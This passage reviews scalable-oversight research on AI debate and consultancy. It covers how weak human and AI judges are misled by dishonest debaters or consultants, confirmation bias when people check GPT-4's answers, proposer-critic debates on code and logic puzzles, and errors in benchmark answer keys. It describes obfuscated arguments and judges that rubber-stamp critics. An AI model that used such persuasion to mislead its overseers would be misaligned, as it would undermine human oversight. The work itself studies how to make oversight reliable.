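Judges with mainstream views were especially easy to talk out of a correct answer. When a consultant wrongly contradicted them, only 40% kept their original answer. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Sceptical judges were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but the difference was not statistically significant.

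The choice of judges also favours debate in this comparison. All 68 judges took part in the consultancy sessions first. Rahman and colleagues then invited 51 of them to judge debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Before hearing any arguments, the debate judges were only about two points more accurate, so they did not know much more about COVID-19. But they were more practised and probably better at weighing arguments, so some of the ten-point difference in final accuracy may come from this selection.

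Judges were overconfident after both debate and consultancy, but less so after debate. The Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the truth, was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. Lower is better, and a judge who always said 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the consultancy judges did.

AI judges scored about as well as people. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after debates, and 78.5% when the researchers gave it the background and beliefs of one of the human judges and shared these with the debaters. Only AI judges assessed a second set of 184 claims about climate change. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer sharply reduced accuracy on these claims too, and debates again gave steadier results. About four in five of the climate claims were true, so a judge who called every claim true would have been wrong only about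 20% of the time.

### Judges who have seen the AI system's answer

A supervisor often knows an AI system's answer before starting to check it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied this situation with 106 freelancers and 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Experts had verified the answers. Participants gave a probability for each option, saw GPT-4's answer, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. The researchers told them that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions for checking its answer.

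GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without them, so they would have done slightly better by copying GPT-4 every time. Doing research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as support. But a layperson can easily search for 20 minutes on a difficult legal question without finding the relevant exception.

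A debate opponent might help here, because its job is to find the contradiction. In a smaller experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people discuss questions from the same subjects with GPT-3.5, and also showed half of them a one-turn argument for each option. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. People who only talked to it were right 69% of the time, which was significantly lower, and those who also saw the two arguments were right 73% of the time. The arguments may have helped, but people still did no better than the model they were supposed to be checking. Longer exchanges might help more, and Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study free-form debate directly in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

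Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed transcripts from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, in which people working with an AI model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual exam questions, participants were most accurate when they did not converse with the model, and longer conversations were associated with more wrong answers. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy raises accuracy without anyone detecting a mistake, and it fails once the model is more accurate than the judge on every question.

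They therefore recommend open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it believes, as the baseline to beat. They knew of no published experiment with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy. The debate experiments of Carro and Rahman do not provide one, because their consultants argued for the wrong side about half the time.

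### What the experts checked

Some answers in these experiments were checked more carefully than others. Several specialists tested each GPQA question, but no specialist checked the statements that Carro and colleagues wrote from published sources, and at least one pair is doubtful. According to the statement labelled true, a US ban on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s constrained an existing market. According to the one labelled false, the government funded research into supersonic airliners and then abandoned them. But the ban came in 1973, three years before Concorde carried its first paying passengers, and Congress had cancelled a publicly funded American supersonic airliner in 1971. An aviation historian might well have agreed with some of the judges who were marked wrong.

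Even GPQA's checks cover only answers, not arguments. They show that specialists can usually find the right option and that clever non-specialists usually cannot, even with web access. Nobody wrote the best argument for each wrong option and tested whether a layperson could find the flaw in it, or recognise the flaw if someone pointed it out. A debate judge has to recognise flaws that a debater points out, and an honest debater can succeed only if the judge is able to do this.

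*FindTheFlaws* (2025) is a collection of worked solutions, including solutions to GPQA questions, in which experts have marked the errors. It reports that the location of an error is often ambiguous even to someone who knows both the right answer and the flawed one. This is a milder problem than an obfuscated argument, whose flaw nobody can find, but it makes it easier for a dishonest debater to claim that a challenged step is harmless.

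For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, Recchia and colleagues asked experts which of its suggestions would help a non-expert discover the mistake. The experts found at least one for every question, but on average only 39% of the suggestions were useful, and participants could not tell which ones to follow.

Judges can also miss a flaw that the honest debater has pointed out. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge chose the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the other side's argument. Of another 12 wrong verdicts, on questions about common misconceptions, half arose because the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose the interpretation that favored its side.

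An error rate of 30% on expert-checked claims therefore does not show whether better debaters could have lowered it. Experimenters could test this by asking a specialist to mark and explain the flaw in each argument that misled a judge, then showing the explanation to new lay judges. If most of them still chose the wrong answer, more skilful debating would probably not have helped much. The measured error rate might also understate how often debate fails, because questions on which specialists agree may be the least prone to obfuscated arguments.

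## Mathematics, code and logic puzzles with machine-checked answers

In mathematics, programming and logic, a computer can score thousands of answers in the hours an expert may need to check one difficult claim. Experts also sometimes disagree about such claims. The experimenter doesn't have to hide anything from the judge, which can see the whole problem and answer. Its only disadvantage is that it reasons less well than the debaters. However, the computer usually checks only the answer, while the judge also has to assess the argument for it.

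### What the computer checks

| Task | What the computer checks | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem with a numerical answer | Whether the final number matches the recorded one | The reasoning that led to the number |
| Programming problem | The program's output on a set of test inputs | Its output on all other inputs |
| ARC-AGI-2 puzzle | Every cell of the output grid | The rule the solver had in mind |
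| Formal proof in Lean | Every step of the proof | Whether the formal statement means what its author intended |

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. An answer is correct only if every cell is right.

Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It is the only one of the four checks that tests the argument itself. A user states a theorem in formal notation and writes out the proof, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results.

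Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary prose, which is much harder to check automatically. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes one automatic grader for final answers, which mainly has to handle differences in format, and another for written proofs. The proof grader had a reference solution and marking guidelines, but the researchers still based their main results on grading by human experts. *FATE* (2025), a set of algebra problems for testing formal proofs, also relied on algebraists to judge the proofs that models wrote in prose. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading university-level proofs and marking the errors.

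Automatic graders can make the same mistakes as a debate judge. The grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) gave too much credit to well-organised proofs whose central claim was false. It often treated a fatal error as a missing justification, and it rewarded technical vocabulary without checking that the method applied.

Once Lean has verified a proof, a debate judge has little left to decide. An experimenter could still use Lean's results as an answer key by running debates on a faithful prose version of each proof and hiding the results from the judge.

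### Debates between a proposer and a critic

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested proposer-critic debate on the other three kinds of task. The proposer and critic are copies of one model, and the judge is a weaker model from the same family. The critic gives its decision and reasons, and then both sides write rebuttals.

In this format, nobody has to defend an answer they know is wrong. Having to do so was a problem in a New York University project, where people with no programming experience chose between two possible outputs of a function after hearing AI models argue. According to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, the researchers dropped the project mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus argued too poorly for wrong answers on easy questions.

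The drawback of the format is that the critic may agree with the proposer, leaving no dispute. A researcher who had worked on adversarial debate objected in the post's comments that the format was closer to a grading aid than to debate, and that oversight research needs to test the adversarial version. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their format is not adversarial and said they wanted to test both versions.

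The debates covered 976 problems from CodeContests+, a collection of competitive programming problems with hidden tests, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Working alone, the debaters solved 65% to 74% of the code problems, and the judges solved 52% to 65%. The gap was wider on the puzzles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 63% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 13%.

### Results on code and logic puzzles

The baseline is open consultancy. The table gives false acceptances as a share of all verdicts.

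| Task | Debater / judge | Error rate, consultancy | Error rate, debate | False acceptances, consultancy | False acceptances, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 19.2% | 8.3% | 18.3% | 8.3% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 30.3% | 19.3% | 27.7% | 18.5% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 19.5% | 12.1% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 18.1% | 16.9% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
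| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 23.6% | 22.4% | 13.3% | 14.9% |

Debate clearly helped the first three pairings and made no significant difference to the other two. In the three that improved, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while false rejections were already rare and changed little. For training, reducing false acceptances is more useful than reducing false rejections, because a false acceptance rewards a wrong answer.

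The overall error rates look low partly because most of the solutions were right. Qwen3.5-122B wrote a wrong program for about 26% of the coding problems, so the overall rates imply that its judge accepted roughly 60% of the wrong programs after consultancy and still accepted a third of them after debate.

A few months earlier, in February 2026, two of the same researchers, Elasky and Nakasako, reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons and better in only one. They used smaller models, including GPT-5-mini as the debater and GPT-5-nano as the judge. When two debaters each defended their own program, the judge accepted 90% of the wrong programs, compared with 39% after consultancy and 30% when it saw only the programs. Elasky and Nakasako suggested that a judge who hears two confident debaters answer each other's objections assumes that at least one must be right.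 They later attributed much of debate's poor performance to faulty tests and ambiguous problem statements.

### Mathematics problems with a final answer

Elasky and colleagues at first left mathematics out because, in pilot debates, models often reached the right number through steps that made no sense. To find out whether the models had memorised the answers, the researchers collected olympiad problems published in the previous few months, and the same thing happened. In one pilot debate that ended with the correct number, the proposer assumed that a particular sequence gave the largest value of an expression, and the critic repeated the assumption without proving it.

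The error rate is hard to interpret when a solution reaches the correct answer but doesn't justify its central step. If a judge rejects the solution because of this gap, the experimenter records a false rejection even though the judge assessed the argument well, and a judge who overlooks the gap gets credit for a correct verdict.

In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues nevertheless added three sets of olympiad problems, including the new ones. They scored only the final answers, so the same difficulty applies. They analysed 721 to 745 problems for each model pairing. Debate beat consultancy for Qwen3.5-122B/35B and for gpt-oss, but not for the smaller Qwen pairing. Including these results, debate beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and task.

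The next table compares all four formats using macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. In "answer only", the judge sees the solution but no further argument. In "one critique", it also sees the critic's first message but no rebuttals.

| Task | Debater / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
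| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

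The count of five out of eight depends on using consultancy as the baseline. In mathematics, the gpt-oss judge did as well with the answer alone as with a debate. Debate beat consultancy there because the consultant made the judge do worse. When Elasky and colleagues read transcripts from the weaker pairings, they found that consultancy led judges to agree with wrong solutions much more often than debate or the answer alone did.

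### When a critic helps

A common reason for expecting critics to help is that a model may be better at checking solutions than at producing them. That was true of all five pairings on code and logic, including the two that gained nothing from debate. Elasky and colleagues conclude that two other conditions matter. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

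They tested the first condition by keeping the Qwen3.5-122B code debates and replacing the judge. When the judge was also Qwen3.5-122B, the score after debate barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.837, but the score after consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805. The advantage of debate therefore shrank from 14 percentage points to about 3. A stronger judge could find more of the errors itself and needed the critic less.

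The advantage of debate also depended on the judge's prompt, which originally told the judge to be sceptical of the proposer and work through its own example. With a simpler prompt, the smaller judge did better after consultancy, and the advantage of debate fell from 14 points to 7. With both the simpler prompt and the stronger judge, it was about 2 points and no longer statistically significant. Part of the original benefit therefore came from a prompt that made the judge do worse when there was no critic.

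For the second condition, the researchers had Claude Opus read transcripts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself before reaching a correct verdict. In the three pairings that improved, judges did so in at least 91% of the full debates reviewed. The gpt-oss judge checked 82% of the time after consultancy but only 31% after debate, and the smaller Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%. No person verified these labels. The two pairings that failed met neither condition, so the experiment cannot show whether meeting one would have been enough.

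### How closely the judge follows the critic

Even the judges that benefited from debate relied heavily on the critic. For Qwen3.5-122B/35B, the judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Recall was 0.903 and 0.564 for gpt-oss, and 0.775 and 0.522 for the smaller Qwen pairing.

Elasky and colleagues warn against using these figures to compare pairings. A better critic makes fewer mistakes, and the questions it still gets wrong are probably harder. The same problem affects the comparison within each pairing, because a question the critic gets wrong is likely to be hard for the judge too. Some of the drop would probably have occurred even if the judge had ignored the critic.

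The overall error rates show the same pattern. On code, the Qwen3.5-122B critic endorsed a wrong program in 7.2% of debates and objected to a correct one in 3.5%. The judge accepted a wrong program in 8.7% and rejected a correct one in 3.4%. On the logic puzzles, the Gemini critic endorsed a wrong grid in 8.3% of debates, and the judge accepted a wrong grid in 8.3%. For Opus, the figures were 20.2% and 18.5%.

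In their June update, Elasky and colleagues say the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's decision, even though it was told to verify the solution itself. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the successful judges nearly always did some checking. The judges may have made only superficial checks before adopting the critic's conclusion.

The measured error rate therefore mostly reflects how often the critic is wrong. If critics miss more flaws on the target questions, judges will probably miss more too. Using one model family for all three roles may make this worse, since the judge may miss the same flaws as the critic.

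### Debates without rebuttals

Rebuttals did not measurably change the quality of the verdicts. In the three successful pairings on code and logic, the judge reached the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. Rebuttals changed more of the smaller Qwen judge's verdicts on code, 104 from reject to accept and 28 from accept to reject, but its score did not improve. Kenton and colleagues had also found that shortening debates made little difference.

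These results do not test the idea that successive exchanges narrow a large dispute until the judge can settle it. One message from the critic provided nearly all of the benefit, and both sides wrote each round of rebuttals at the same time. Elasky and colleagues note that rebuttals might still be useful in training, which they did not study.

### Failing inputs and flawed proofs

One of the coding problems shows how easily a single input can refute a wrong program. The program receives two whole numbers, *n* and *s*, and must build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*, using as few branches per node as possible. If no such tree exists, it must print "No". A node's subtree is that node and everything below it.

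The proposer's program treated every *s* from *n* to *n*(*n* + 1)/2 as possible. The upper limit is right, but the lower limit should be 2*n* − 1. The total is smallest when all the other nodes are directly below the root, so that the root's subtree has *n* nodes and each of the other *n* − 1 subtrees has one.

Take *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. Three nodes can form only two shapes:

- With two nodes directly below the root, the total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5.
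- With the nodes in a chain, the total is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.

No tree has a total of 3, so the program should print "No", but it prints "Yes" and a tree whose total is 5. This error makes the program incorrect, whatever the proposer says about the rest of the code.

When the judge saw only the program, it worked through the examples supplied with the problem and one trivial case, then accepted the program. After the debate, it tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3 and rejected the program. Elasky and colleagues credit the critic with pointing out the correct lower limit. In the full transcript, however, the critic endorses the program. Its reasoning reaches the figure 2*n* − 1, but it then decides to keep defending the program because of an instruction not to change position. The judge may have noticed the figure in that reasoning or found the error independently.

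A debate can fail even when a short refutation exists, because the critic and the judge may not find it. Another problem asks how many grid points must be blocked to separate the points within a distance *n* of the origin from all the others. The proposer's program rounded *n* up to a power of two and multiplied by four, which gives the right answers for the three examples supplied, *n* = 1, 2 and 3. For *n* = 4, it prints 16 instead of 20. Neither the critic nor the judge tried 4. The critic misread the code and claimed that it failed on other inputs, and the judge accepted the program.

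In this case, the judge was right to dismiss the objection about *n* = 0, because the program in the transcript handles that input correctly. The judge's mistake was to conclude that the program must therefore be correct. Elasky and colleagues instead present the case as one where the judge ignored a valid objection.

A program has to work on every permitted input, so one failure is enough to reject it. A long proof may offer no such refutation, because a proof can be invalid even though its conclusion is true, and then no counterexample to the conclusion exists. A critic that suspects an error in a 300-step proof has to find the faulty step and show that the conclusion depends on it. Sometimes that step is a false general claim with a simple counterexample, but often it is plausible and does not follow from the earlier steps. The proposer can reply that the missing details are routine, and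 the judge may have to try to supply them to settle the matter. In an obfuscated argument, the critic cannot identify which step to examine.

Using tests makes this difference larger. The answer key counts a program as wrong only if it fails at least one test, so for every program marked wrong, the test set already contains an input that refutes it. A program with a fault that no test exposes counts as correct. These experiments therefore leave out the wrong programs whose faults are hardest to find, which are the closest equivalent in code to an obfuscated argument.

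## Checking the answer key and computing the judge's error rate

The tests that serve as answer keys for programming questions sometimes pass faulty programs or fail working ones, and the keys for science and reading questions sometimes name the wrong option. An experimenter who counts how often the judge disagrees with the key is therefore counting both the judge's mistakes and the key's. On some popular benchmarks, more of the disagreements come from the key's mistakes than from the judge's.

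### Auditing the key

*Jais 3* (2026), a report on Arabic-language AI, cites earlier estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of labels in ten standard test sets were wrong, and that 6.49% of questions in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, contained errors. Coding benchmarks can be much worse. Elasky and colleagues gave up on BigCodeBench, APPS and OMNI-Math because too many recorded answers were unreliable, and had to improve the answers to one set of olympiad problems before using it.

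*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes an audit, carried out mostly by language models, that found at least one problem in 646 of BigCodeBench's 1,140 Python tasks. Ambiguous descriptions were the most common problem, followed by faulty tests and tests too weak to catch a bad program. One task was to produce a series of dates with one date for each day in a given range, including the first and last days. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten dates, but the correct answer according to the test was nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge accepted them, but the programs failed the tests. An experimenter relying on those tests would have recorded the judge's correct decision as a false acceptance.

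The audit began with debates about the original tasks, because a well-argued disagreement often points to a faulty description or test. This method finds bad questions with little effort, but if the experimenter corrects the key to match what the debaters said and then scores the same debates against it, the key is no longer an independent check. The auditors reduced this risk by rejecting any new test that the benchmark's own reference solution failed.

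Human review does not guarantee a correct answer key. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model must repair real software, and three engineers checked each one before the set's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported on an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed. Of these, 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description, and many of the tests rejected working code. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name failed.

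OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

OpenAI audited only tasks that the model often failed, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to all of SWE-bench Verified. If all the other tasks were sound, about 16% of the set would be flawed. Auditing only apparent failures also misses cases where a model gets credit for matching a wrong key. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) measured both effects on a set of difficult photographs. When the researchers accepted corrected labels alongside the original ones, the best model's accuracy rose by 8.0 percentage points. In a comparison that also removed credit for matching a wrong label, its accuracy rose by only 1.0 point, because it lost almost as many successes as it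 gained.

A better audit includes questions that seem to have no problems. *From Small to Large* (2026) used an AI auditor to check 612 medical questions, including 60 chosen at random from those all twelve tested models had answered correctly. The auditor was not told which questions these were, and had to choose its own answer before rating the key. A second AI reviewer then tried to defend the key against each complaint, and 125 of the 136 complaints survived. Removing those questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three percentage points.

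An automated auditor makes mistakes too, so its raw error count needs checking against a sample that people have examined. *SALUS* (2026) does this for benchmarks in which a model turns questions into database queries. The researchers labelled 200 random tasks from each benchmark by hand, measured how often the auditor caught real errors and how often it raised false alarms, and used those rates to adjust its total. They estimate that about 37% of the tasks in one benchmark and 27% in another contain errors.

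After each debate in the New York experiment with human debaters, the debaters rated on a five-point scale whether the answer marked correct was in fact correct. They called it completely ambiguous or arguable 10% of the time, and probably or definitely wrong 3% of the time. Counting each arguable answer as having a 50% chance of being right, Michael and colleagues estimated that even an ideal judge would agree with the answer key only about 92.5% of the time.

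### Correcting for errors in the key

If the experimenter knows roughly how often the key is wrong, a short calculation can remove its effect. Let *e* be the judge's true error rate, *k* the share of questions on which the key names the wrong option, and *d* the share of verdicts that disagree with the key. When there are two options, a verdict can disagree with the key in two ways:

- The judge is wrong and the key is right. If the two kinds of error are independent, this happens with probability *e*(1 − *k*).
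- The judge is right and the key is wrong, which happens with probability (1 − *e*)*k*.

If both are wrong, they have picked the same option and the experimenter sees no disagreement. Adding the two cases gives

*d* = *e*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *e*)*k* = *k* + *e*(1 − 2*k*),

and therefore

*e* = (*d* − *k*) ÷ (1 − 2*k*).

In the New York debates, 24 of 154 verdicts disagreed with the key, so *d* is 15.6%. If we take *k* to be 7.5%, which is how far the researchers' estimate falls short of a perfect score, the formula gives a true error rate of about 9.5%.

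Errors in the answer key that are independent of the judge's errors pull the measured error rate towards 50%. They therefore make any judge who does better than chance look worse, and they distort the results of very good judges most. If a judge is wrong on 1% of questions and the key is wrong on 3%, the measured error rate is 3.9%, and in three quarters of the recorded errors the judge was right and the key was wrong.

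The formula is a special case of a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. It assumes that a key error is equally likely whether the judge is right or wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the general version to AI graders, which may reject right answers and accept wrong ones at different rates.

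That assumption probably fails for the New York debates. If it held, the judge would have been right and the key wrong in about ten of the 24 recorded errors. But when Michael and colleagues read the debates, they blamed a bad question for only three of the errors (13%). One likely reason is that they had asked judges to choose the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct. Debaters could sometimes guess that answer even when they disagreed with it, so judges may often have agreed with the key on faulty questions. If the key was wrong in only three of the errors, the true error rate was about 14%, and the formula corrects too much.

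Errors in the answer key can also affect one method more than another. If they are independent of the judge's errors and equally common in debate and consultancy, they multiply the difference between the two error rates by 1 − 2*k*, which shrinks the difference but cannot reverse it. With *k* at 7.5%, a true difference of 10 points would appear as 8.5. However, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* argues that faulty tests in BigCodeBench hurt debate more, because a critic gains by pointing out any mismatch between the description and the tests. A critic could truthfully say that a correct program would fail a faulty test. Such faults may partly explain debate's poor results in the February 2026 experiments.

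Some errors in the answer key make the judge look better than it is, as when weak tests pass a broken program and the judge accepts it too. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, human reviewers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. The experimenter therefore needs to know what kinds of errors the key contains, as well as how many. A corrected error rate below zero is a clear sign that the estimate of *k* is wrong, that the errors are not independent, or that the sample is too small.

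### Saturated benchmarks

As models approach a perfect score, most of the remaining "errors" may come from the benchmark. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed every attempt. On three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the model was wrong in only four of the 152 cases. The rest came from faulty questions, wrong reference answers and automatic graders that rejected correct answers. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6), although it equals the key's answer, √6*P*/18.

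Elasky and colleagues dropped the benchmarks ZebraLogic, ARC-AGI, Knights and Knaves, and HumanEval+ because their models already scored about as high as the quality of the labels allowed.

Saturation causes a second problem when a proposer chooses its own answer, because the judge sees few wrong answers. If the proposer is wrong on 2% of 1,000 questions, only 20 debates test whether the judge can reject a wrong answer. Even a few errors in the answer key would then have a large effect, since many of the answers marked wrong might be right.

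### What the judge knew before the debate

With a reliable key, the experimenter can measure how well the judge does without a debate, either by having it answer the questions itself or by having it assess the proposer's answers without any arguments. Claude Opus 4.5 solved only 29% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles itself, but it correctly judged 63% of Opus 4.6's answers. The second figure is the better baseline for a proposer-critic debate, because in both cases the judge decides whether the proposer's answer is correct.

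Michael and colleagues measured how much human judges learned by comparing the probabilities the judges gave before and after the arguments. They measured this in bits, where one bit is a move from 50% to certainty in the right answer. Judges gained 0.09 bits per round from human debates and only 0.01 from human consultancies.

Scoring the judges' final probabilities reveals a weakness in consultancy that counting right and wrong verdicts misses. Under the rule used in New York, a judge who immediately declares a toss-up scores −1. The average was −0.89 for human debate and −1.24 for human consultancy, so consultancy judges would have scored better by immediately declaring a toss-up, even though they were right 74% of the time. Most of their 0.24 shortfall came from the penalty for extra rounds, which lowered their average by roughly 0.15 to 0.2. Even without that penalty, they would have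 done no better than a toss-up, because the rule penalises confident mistakes heavily.

An AI judge may also have memorized the benchmark during training, a problem called contamination. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on SWE-bench Verified, and each could reproduce details of some tasks or their reference solutions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one task's description and solution from only the task's ID.

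Contamination matters more for the judge than for the debaters. The debaters are meant to be well informed, so it does little harm if they have memorised a story they can read anyway. But a judge that has memorised the answer can get the question right without using the debate, so the measured error rate can be lower than the rate on unseen questions. If the judge does well when it answers directly, without a debate, this could come from memory or skill, and new or private questions help to separate the two. Memorisation can also undermine the correction for errors in the key, because a judge that has memorised a wrong answer from the key will repeat it.

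### False acceptances and false rejections

When the experimenter assigns the sides, every debate has one right and one wrong answer. A judge who picks the wrong side both accepts a wrong answer and rejects a right one, so a single error rate covers both errors.

In proposer-critic debate, the proposer is usually right. If 95% of its answers are correct, a judge who approves everything has an error rate of only 5% but never catches a mistake. The experimenter needs to report false acceptances and false rejections separately and state the denominator used for each rate.

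*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports false acceptances as a share of all debates. In the logic debates between copies of Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5, this share was 18.5%. The proposer was wrong on 39.5% of the puzzles, so the judge accepted 18.5 ÷ 39.5, or about 47%, of the wrong answers. The paper calls the 18.5% figure the "false positive rate", but statisticians normally use that term for the 47% figure.

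The published percentages are precise enough to recover the counts. The proposer was right on 72 of the 119 puzzles and wrong on 47. The last row of the table adds an imaginary judge who accepts every answer.

| What the judge saw | Error rate | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 37% | 19 of 47 (40%) | 25 of 72 (35%) | 0.62 | 62% |
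| Consultancy | 30% | 33 of 47 (70%) | 3 of 72 (4%) | 0.62 | 63% |
| Debate | 19% | 22 of 47 (47%) | 1 of 72 (1%) | 0.77 | 76% |
| Accepts every answer | 39% | 47 of 47 (100%) | 0 of 72 (0%) | 0.38 | 50% |

Consultancy lowered the judge's error rate from 37% to 30%, but that figure alone is misleading because the consultant made the judge more likely to accept any answer, including wrong ones. The judge accepted 40% of wrong answers when it saw the answer alone and 70% after hearing the consultant. With debate, it accepted 47% of wrong answers and almost never rejected correct ones.

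### Macro-F1, Youden's J and balanced accuracy

Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1 so that a judge could not score well simply by agreeing with the proposer. It combines two scores, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. Each is

2 × correct verdicts of that kind ÷ (2 × correct verdicts of that kind + all wrong verdicts).

In the Opus debates, the judge accepted 71 right answers, rejected 25 wrong ones and made 23 errors in total. The two scores are 142/165 = 0.86 and 50/73 = 0.68, and their average is 0.77.

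Elasky and colleagues defended this choice by saying that the Opus 4.5 judge always agreed with its consultant, which would give it 60.8% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.378. A judge that accepted every answer would get those scores, but the real judge rejected 17 answers after consultancy, and its macro-F1 in their own results was 0.615. The example still shows why accuracy can mislead.

Julian Michael, who led the New York experiments, objected that macro-F1 could favour debate unfairly, because it rewards judges whose verdicts are more evenly split. Suppose half the answers are right and two judges guess at random. A judge who says "correct" half the time gets a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one who says it 90% of the time gets about 0.40. Michael put the second figure at 0.18, which is too low, but he was right that the first judge scores higher without being any better at telling right answers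 from wrong ones. Judges agree with the proposer more often after consultancy than after debate, so debate might score better for this reason alone.

Elasky and colleagues replied with two checks. First, they calculated what judges would score if they guessed at random but accepted answers as often as the real judges did. For the stronger Qwen pairing on code, guessing gave 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy. This difference of about one point is far too small to explain the 14-point gap they had measured. They then rescored the results with Youden's *J*:

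*J* = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted.

A perfect judge scores 1. A judge who guesses at random or accepts everything scores 0 on average. Debate still beat consultancy in all five combinations of models and task where it had done so before.

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend an easier-to-read version of the same measure. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, which equals (*J* + 1)/2. Unlike accuracy and macro-F1, it does not change just because the test set contains more right answers. In one of their examples, only 8.3% of an AI system's responses broke a rule. One judge caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the acceptable responses, while another caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. The second judge scored higher on accuracy and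 macro-F1, but the first scored higher on balanced accuracy.

*J* is the amount by which being right increases a proposer's chance of approval. In the Opus experiment, a right answer was 26 percentage points more likely than a wrong one to be approved after consultancy, and 52 points more likely after debate. Debate therefore gives a proposer in training a much stronger incentive to be right.

However, *J* weights the two kinds of error equally. The Opus judge had almost the same *J* with the answer alone as after consultancy, although it accepted far more wrong answers after consultancy. A developer who mainly wants to avoid rewarding wrong answers would prefer the answer-only judge. Publishing both underlying rates lets readers make this choice and calculate the error rate for a proposer that is wrong more or less often.

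### Measuring the incentive to be honest

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that researchers should not rank oversight methods by the judge's accuracy. They imagine a method called OpenTrust, in which an AI system chooses an answer and the judge always accepts it. Current models usually choose the right answer on easy questions, so the judge would be very accurate on them without providing any oversight.

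They propose the agent score difference instead. The experimenter runs the method twice, telling the AI system to defend the true answer in one run and the false answer in the other. Each time, the judge gives a probability for the answer that the system defended. The score is

ln(probability when defending the true answer) − ln(probability when defending the false answer).

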